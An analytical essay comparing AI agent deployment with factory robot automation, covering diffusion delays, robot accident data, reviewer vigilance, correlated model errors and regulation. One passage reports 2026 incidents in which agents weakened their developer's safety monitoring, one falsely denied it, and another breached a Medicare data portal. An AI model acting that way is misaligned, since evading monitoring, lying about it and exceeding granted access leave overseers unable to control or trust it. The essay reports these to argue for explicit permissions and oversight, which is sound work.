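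The two sides disagree mainly about what the delay consists of. Part of it is work that capable agents could do, such as moving records, writing tests and documenting how a department operates. If agents cut the yearly set-up cost in the contract example by 90%, from $30,000 to $3,000, contract review would cross its threshold about four months earlier. Cutting the cost of checking the agents' work by 90% would bring it forward by 21 months. So Patel's argument is stronger if agents also make their work much easier to check than if they only install themselves.

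The rest of the delay comes from waiting for other people. An agent can draft a new contract with a union in a minute, but the members still have to vote on it. Customers, courts and regulators also have to decide whom to hold responsible for mistakes. New companies can avoid some of this delay because they have no old departments to reorganise, and they may take business from companies that are slow to change. Such competition seems the most plausible way for AI to be deployed faster than existing organisations can change, though it would be slow in hospitals, banks and other businesses that need a licence.

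People also disagree about whether AI would transform the economy if it automated AI research and so sped up AI progress. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they disagree.

### Which delays carry over from factories

The replacement cycle that slows the spread of factory machines mostly doesn't apply to AI. If carmakers keep their tooling for ten years, they replace about a tenth of it each year, so even a machine that every buyer prefers takes a decade to spread. A company that rents a general model doesn't have to wait for an old one to wear out. Its software contracts may still run for three years, and regulators may need to approve a new medical tool, but these delays are shorter or affect fewer tasks. Forecasts that assume AI will take decades to spread, as robots did, are therefore probably too slow for office work.

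Most of the old delays remain for work with physical objects. Somebody still has to build a repair robot, deliver it and pay for it, and the customer's packaging machine may be twenty years old and designed for human hands.

The lesson about reorganisation applies much better to AI. American firms bought flexible machines but ran them like transfer lines because their managers and incentives had not changed, and a company can waste a general model in the same way. Such mistakes are cheaper to correct with software, since the company can try another arrangement next month without scrapping equipment.

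The need to check its work could delay AI more than it delayed factory machines. An inspector can measure the same hole on every engine block with the same gauge, but a contract or a diagnosis may be wrong in a way that nobody has seen before. The delay will probably be shortest where a computer can do the checking, as in much of programming. Where only an expert can check the work and mistakes can do serious harm, a forecast should allow several years between the first impressive test result and routine use.

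## Where oversight will be needed

A dedicated machine repeats one motion, so its owner can put a guard around that motion, test the guard and inspect it from time to time. A drilling head at Ford's Windsor plant followed the same path hundreds of thousands of times a year. A robot can follow many paths, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains in its technical manual that a robot's movements are predictable only while the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. Some programs include movements so rare that they surprise people, and one program can start another that moves the robot at a different speed or to a different place.

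Engineers therefore guard the whole space that a robot can reach. A fence whose gate stops the robot when opened protects people whatever program is running. But someone teaching the robot a new task often has to stand inside the fence, where the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres a second. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), a text from the 1990s, adds that the robot should move only while the person holds down the control. OSHA also suggests monitoring the checksums of the safety settings, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a setting.

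### What people were doing when robots hurt them

If flexible machines are most dangerous when people change or repair them, we should see it in accident records. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) cited Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, adjustment, cleaning and repair. The current manual repeats the point, but neither document gives figures.

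*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national register of fatal injuries. Reports on 24 of them (58.5%) mentioned maintenance of the robot. Seventeen of these reports described the work, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. People spend far fewer hours repairing robots than working near them, so maintenance must be much more dangerous per hour. If it took up 10% of the hours people spent around robots, it was about 13 times as deadly per hour as the rest of that time.

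The share of deaths that involved maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Some of that increase probably comes from better records. The register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and the share of reports that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classified 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019 and found that 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. Most of the operation accidents happened during abnormal jobs, such as removing a stray object without stopping the robot properly. So the evidence is strong that accidents cluster where a person steps into a process that normally runs without one, but weaker that they cluster in programming and setup, at least by number of accidents.

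Two other collections don't break injuries down by task, so they can't settle the question. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 injury claims, of which 75.7% involved people working together with a robot. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, perhaps because of better safety standards. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counted 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. A guard designed for one kind may therefore give little protection against the other.

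Sources also disagree about how often workers are to blame. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, Japanese investigators blamed faults in the control electronics for more than half of robot accidents and human error for less than a fifth. The robots in the Japanese investigations were older, but the figures also depend on how investigators classify accidents. In one OSHA case, a worker cleaned a sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the robot hit the worker. The worker's behaviour was unsafe, but OSHA also lists missing safeguards among the possible causes.

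### When a model gets a new task, tool or permission

An agent with a new tool, like a robot with a new program, earned its good record on different work. Suppose an agent has read suppliers' invoices and prepared payments for a year with few mistakes, and the company then lets it update suppliers' bank details too. Even if it does both tasks well, it can now turn one misread invoice into a series of payments to the wrong account. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, which a test of the new tool alone doesn't cover.

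Several incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed how permissions can go wrong. Fortune reported that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June. In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the technology magazine Information Age, the government learned of the breach only in September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

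On 20 October, ABC News reported two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent was only trying too hard to finish its task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. For an employer, the motive matters less than the result, which was that an instruction a human colleague would have understood narrowly had a much wider effect.

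These cases are good evidence that an employer should set an agent's permissions explicitly, in the software that connects it to other systems, and not rely on the agent to infer them. The robot records partly show that incidents cluster around repairs, but these cases can't show the same for changeovers, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble or how recently each had received its tools. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to release. Both moves are changeovers, even though the model stays the same.

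For an agent, the equivalent of the robot's slow teaching speed is a period in which it proposes actions and a person carries them out. The length of this period depends on how often the task comes up. If the agent has to pass the earlier test of 299 tasks without a mistake, a company that processes 200,000 invoices a year can finish in less than half a working day. A repair company that handles 2,000 faults a year needs about eight weeks, and a company that handles 100 unusual contracts a year needs three years.

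### Rare and varied work

A general model is most attractive for work like that of the company with 100 unusual contracts, since nobody would build narrow software for it. But that company also has the least evidence about whether the model can do the work. Even a company with plenty of data can have this problem in a small part of its business.

Suppose an insurer gives a model 100,000 claims a year. The model fails on 0.5% of ordinary claims and on 30% of a rare kind that makes up 2% of the total.

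| | Claims | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 490 |
| Rare | 2,000 | 600 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,090 |

The overall failure rate is only about 1.1%, but the rare claims produce 55% of the failures. A random sample of 300 claims would contain only about six of them. If the insurer instead tests 150 claims of each kind, it will easily see the difference in their failure rates. It can then have a person review all the rare claims and none of the others. That takes 2% of the effort of reviewing everything, and a reviewer who catches 90% of bad results would remove about half of all failures.

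Models tend to be less accurate on rare subjects. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that the open model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents in its training data were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. BLOOM is obsolete, and newer models can search for information they lack. GPT-6 Astra also correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, so an unusual task isn't necessarily a hard one. But an employer with only a few past cases can't tell whether its own unusual task is hard for a model.

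The insurer's plan also depends on recognising rare claims in advance. Simple rules catch some of them by checking for a foreign address, an unusually large amount, or a type of document the company has never received before. But if the only sign that a claim is rare is a sentence the model gets wrong, the claim will pass as ordinary. A small random sample of ordinary claims is therefore worth reviewing as well, even if this rarely finds anything.

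### Unattended running, and reviewers who stop noticing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a person who watches an automatic process is a poor safeguard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process plants such as chemical works, where computers controlled normal running and operators had to take over when something went wrong. The paper's argument has several parts:

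- Attention fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator write a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- Skill fades. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, but a formerly experienced one who has only been monitoring may overshoot and set it swinging. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.
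- The operator lacks context. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that.
- The operator may be unable to judge the computer. If a company uses a computer because it decides better than people do, a person can't reliably say which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

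Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. Employers who now hire fewer juniors because AI does the simple work may likewise lack experienced reviewers in ten years.

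Studies of clinicians support parts of this. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The result is not evidence against using the AI while it is working, but any loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

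In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had been trained in using AI, but those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

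The problem in these two experiments differs from the one in the control room. The radiologists were looking closely at every image but gave too much weight to the suggestion, so shorter shifts or louder alarms would not have helped them. Having reviewers record a judgement before seeing the model's would probably help more, but the review would then cost nearly as much as doing the task, so an employer could afford it only for a sample.

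Such a sample can keep reviewers in practice and give the employer a steady supply of independent answers to compare with the model's. At the earlier prices of $1 for the model, $15 for a review and $60 for a person, having people do 5% of the tasks from the beginning and review the model's work on the rest raises the average cost per task from $16 to $18.20, before the cost of redoing bad results. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

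The employer should also measure how many errors the reviewers catch. If the model fails on 1% of tasks, a reviewer who checks 50 results a day sees a bad one about every two days, which is too few to learn much from. The employer could add one known bad result each day and tell the reviewers about it in general terms, without saying which result it is. (Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.) After 20 days, a reviewer who caught 18 of the 20 would have a measured catch rate of 90%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

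When nobody is watching, safety depends on whether the work can stop. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. Even a robot can be dangerous to switch off, because cutting all power might make the arm drop suddenly, according to OSHA's 1987 guidelines. An agent researching a report can stop at any moment, but one that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system can stop safely only if someone has prepared a way to undo the work. Employers should check whether an agent's work can be safely interrupted before they let it run overnight.

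### One model's mistakes in many jobs

Suppose a company runs forty jobs, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If forty unrelated programs do the jobs, more than three will fail in the same month less than once a century. If one general model does all forty and its failures always coincide, the average number of failures is the same, but all forty jobs fail together about once every eight years. A company with enough staff to take over three jobs could almost always cover for the separate programs, but when the general model failed, it would have no one to do the other thirty-seven jobs.

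Real failures coincide less completely than that, because each job has its own instructions and data. Research on how often models make the same mistakes gives some idea of the size of the problem. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents forecast the answers to 50 questions in a simulated market. When all the agents ran on the same model, the correlation between their errors was about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth is

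N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For ten agents this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra agents clearly added very little.

Using several companies' models helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different developers.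 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

These figures exaggerate how alike the models are. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both be badly wrong if it happens, because the event was a surprise. On a multiple-choice test, one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is mistaken, two good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and in particular on whether one allows for some questions being harder than others.

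Differences in difficulty can greatly increase how often two models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is then right 70% of the time. Even if the models have nothing in common except that they find the same questions hard, both will be wrong on about 15% of questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

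This objection matters to developers deciding whether to make their models less alike, but it is of little help to a company that uses one model to check another. The checker still misses the errors on the hard questions, whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers, and found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A person may find the same questions hard, so the right comparison is between the errors a second model would catch and those a person would catch.

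Different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank 60 real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Shared rejections aren't all errors, since firms that judged perfectly by the same job description would all interview the same people and reject the other 75%. The important number is how many good applicants every firm rejects for the same bad reason, and no single firm can find that out from its own records.

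### Rules written for one intended use

Safety law has mostly assumed that makers can state a product's purpose in advance. Three sets of rules show how lawmakers have dealt with products that change.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

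Requiring a new assessment only for changes the manufacturer did not foresee works reasonably well for a robot. The manufacturer can plan for any program that stays inside a given fence and below a given weight and speed, so an ordinary changeover needs no new assessment. Replacing the gripper with a saw probably would. The rule is harder to apply to a general model because its developer expects customers to use it for almost anything. If all those uses count as foreseen, no new assessment is ever required, but if only the uses the developer lists count, new assessments would be needed every day.

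The EU's AI Act divides the problem in two. joiningdots, in *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a blog post from July 2026, explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. The dates have moved apart as well:

| What the rules cover | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | in force since 2 August 2025 |
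| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk uses because the technical standards and the bodies to assess compliance weren't ready. In Europe, developers of general models will therefore have duties for 28 months before the matching duties for high-risk uses apply. During that time, an employer that uses a general model to rank job applicants must still obey discrimination and data protection laws.

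The Act also covers changeovers. A company that gives a general AI system a high-risk purpose becomes that system's provider, with duties similar to those of a company that built one. This puts the responsibility on the party that knows about the new use. But a manager could trigger the rule by typing a paragraph of instructions, perhaps without realising that the company had taken on any legal duty.

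The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI in December 2024.

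For instance, a company could plan to retrain its mammogram reader for a new type of scanner, but not to read lung scans, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use. The plans therefore suit narrow software that improves over time. They are much less help to a hospital that uses a general model for many purposes, especially if the model's vendor decides when to replace it.

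### Checking the model or checking each use

Evaluating a general model is cheap per job because the cost is spread over so many jobs. If a $10 million evaluation covers a model that customers use for 200,000 different jobs, it costs $50 a job. In an earlier example, preparing the correct answers to test a single job made up of hour-long specialist tasks cost about $18,000, and doing this for all 200,000 jobs would cost $3.6 billion. If the evaluation finds a fault, the developer can also correct it for every customer at once, whereas the maker of a machine tool has to visit or recall each machine.

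But the evaluators can't know what each customer has connected to the model. As joiningdots points out, most people now use a model inside a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it instructions, tools and checks. A harness can send arithmetic to a calculator, for example. This makes errors rarer but harder to predict, because they depend on whether the system uses the calculator when it should. Two companies using the same model can therefore have quite different failure rates.

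Each kind of oversight also misses problems that the other can find. An employer that tests its own recruitment tool carefully could comply with every rule and still reject the same good applicants as all its competitors. Discovering that requires comparing results across companies, which the model's developer or a regulator is better placed to do. An evaluation of the model may show that it tends to go beyond its instructions, but only the employer knows that somebody gave it access to the bank details last week. So evaluations of the model are the better protection against shared failure, while each workplace needs to watch for new permissions, rare cases and tired reviewers.

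Hasan and colleagues argue that general models seem simple because the difficult work has moved from the user to other parts of the organisation, such as compliance and data management. They describe the controls on model risk and the multidisciplinary oversight group behind Morgan Stanley's tool for writing up meetings. A large bank can afford this, because every million minutes the tool saves is worth about $1 million at $60 an hour. A firm with five advisers would have to buy the oversight from a vendor or do without.

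The main objection to checking every use of a flexible machine is that the checks remove the reason for having one. Suppose a company thinks of 100 small new tasks for its agent each year, and each would save $400. If every new task needs a $1,000 review, none is worth doing, and the company loses $40,000 a year in savings. Staff might also use the agent without telling anyone, which would be worse than a lighter review that they followed.

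The company can avoid most of this loss by sorting the tasks. Suppose a quick look at each costs $20, and 90 of the 100 only involve reading internal documents and preparing drafts. The company approves these and drops the other ten, which would have let the agent pay people or change records. It saves $36,000 and spends $2,000 on sorting, for a net saving of $34,000, or 85% of the possible gain. But if one of the 90 was misclassified and causes a $50,000 loss, that is more than a year's savings.

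Restricting what an AI agent can do is more dependable than using a form to sort out which tasks need review. If the agent's account can't make payments or send messages outside the company, a sorting mistake does much less harm, and the company doesn't have to examine each new task so closely. Factories kept most of the benefit of reprogrammable robots this way, by thoroughly testing the limits on the robots' movement and then letting people write new programs within them.

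But limits on permissions can't prevent bad advice. An agent can misread a contract while staying within its permissions, and the harm comes when somebody signs. For such work, the company has to pay for expert review, which will sometimes cost more than the model saves. If the work follows fixed rules, the model can write an ordinary program that the company checks once, in some cases with a formal proof. If the work needs fresh judgement each time and mistakes are very expensive, the specialist may still be cheaper.
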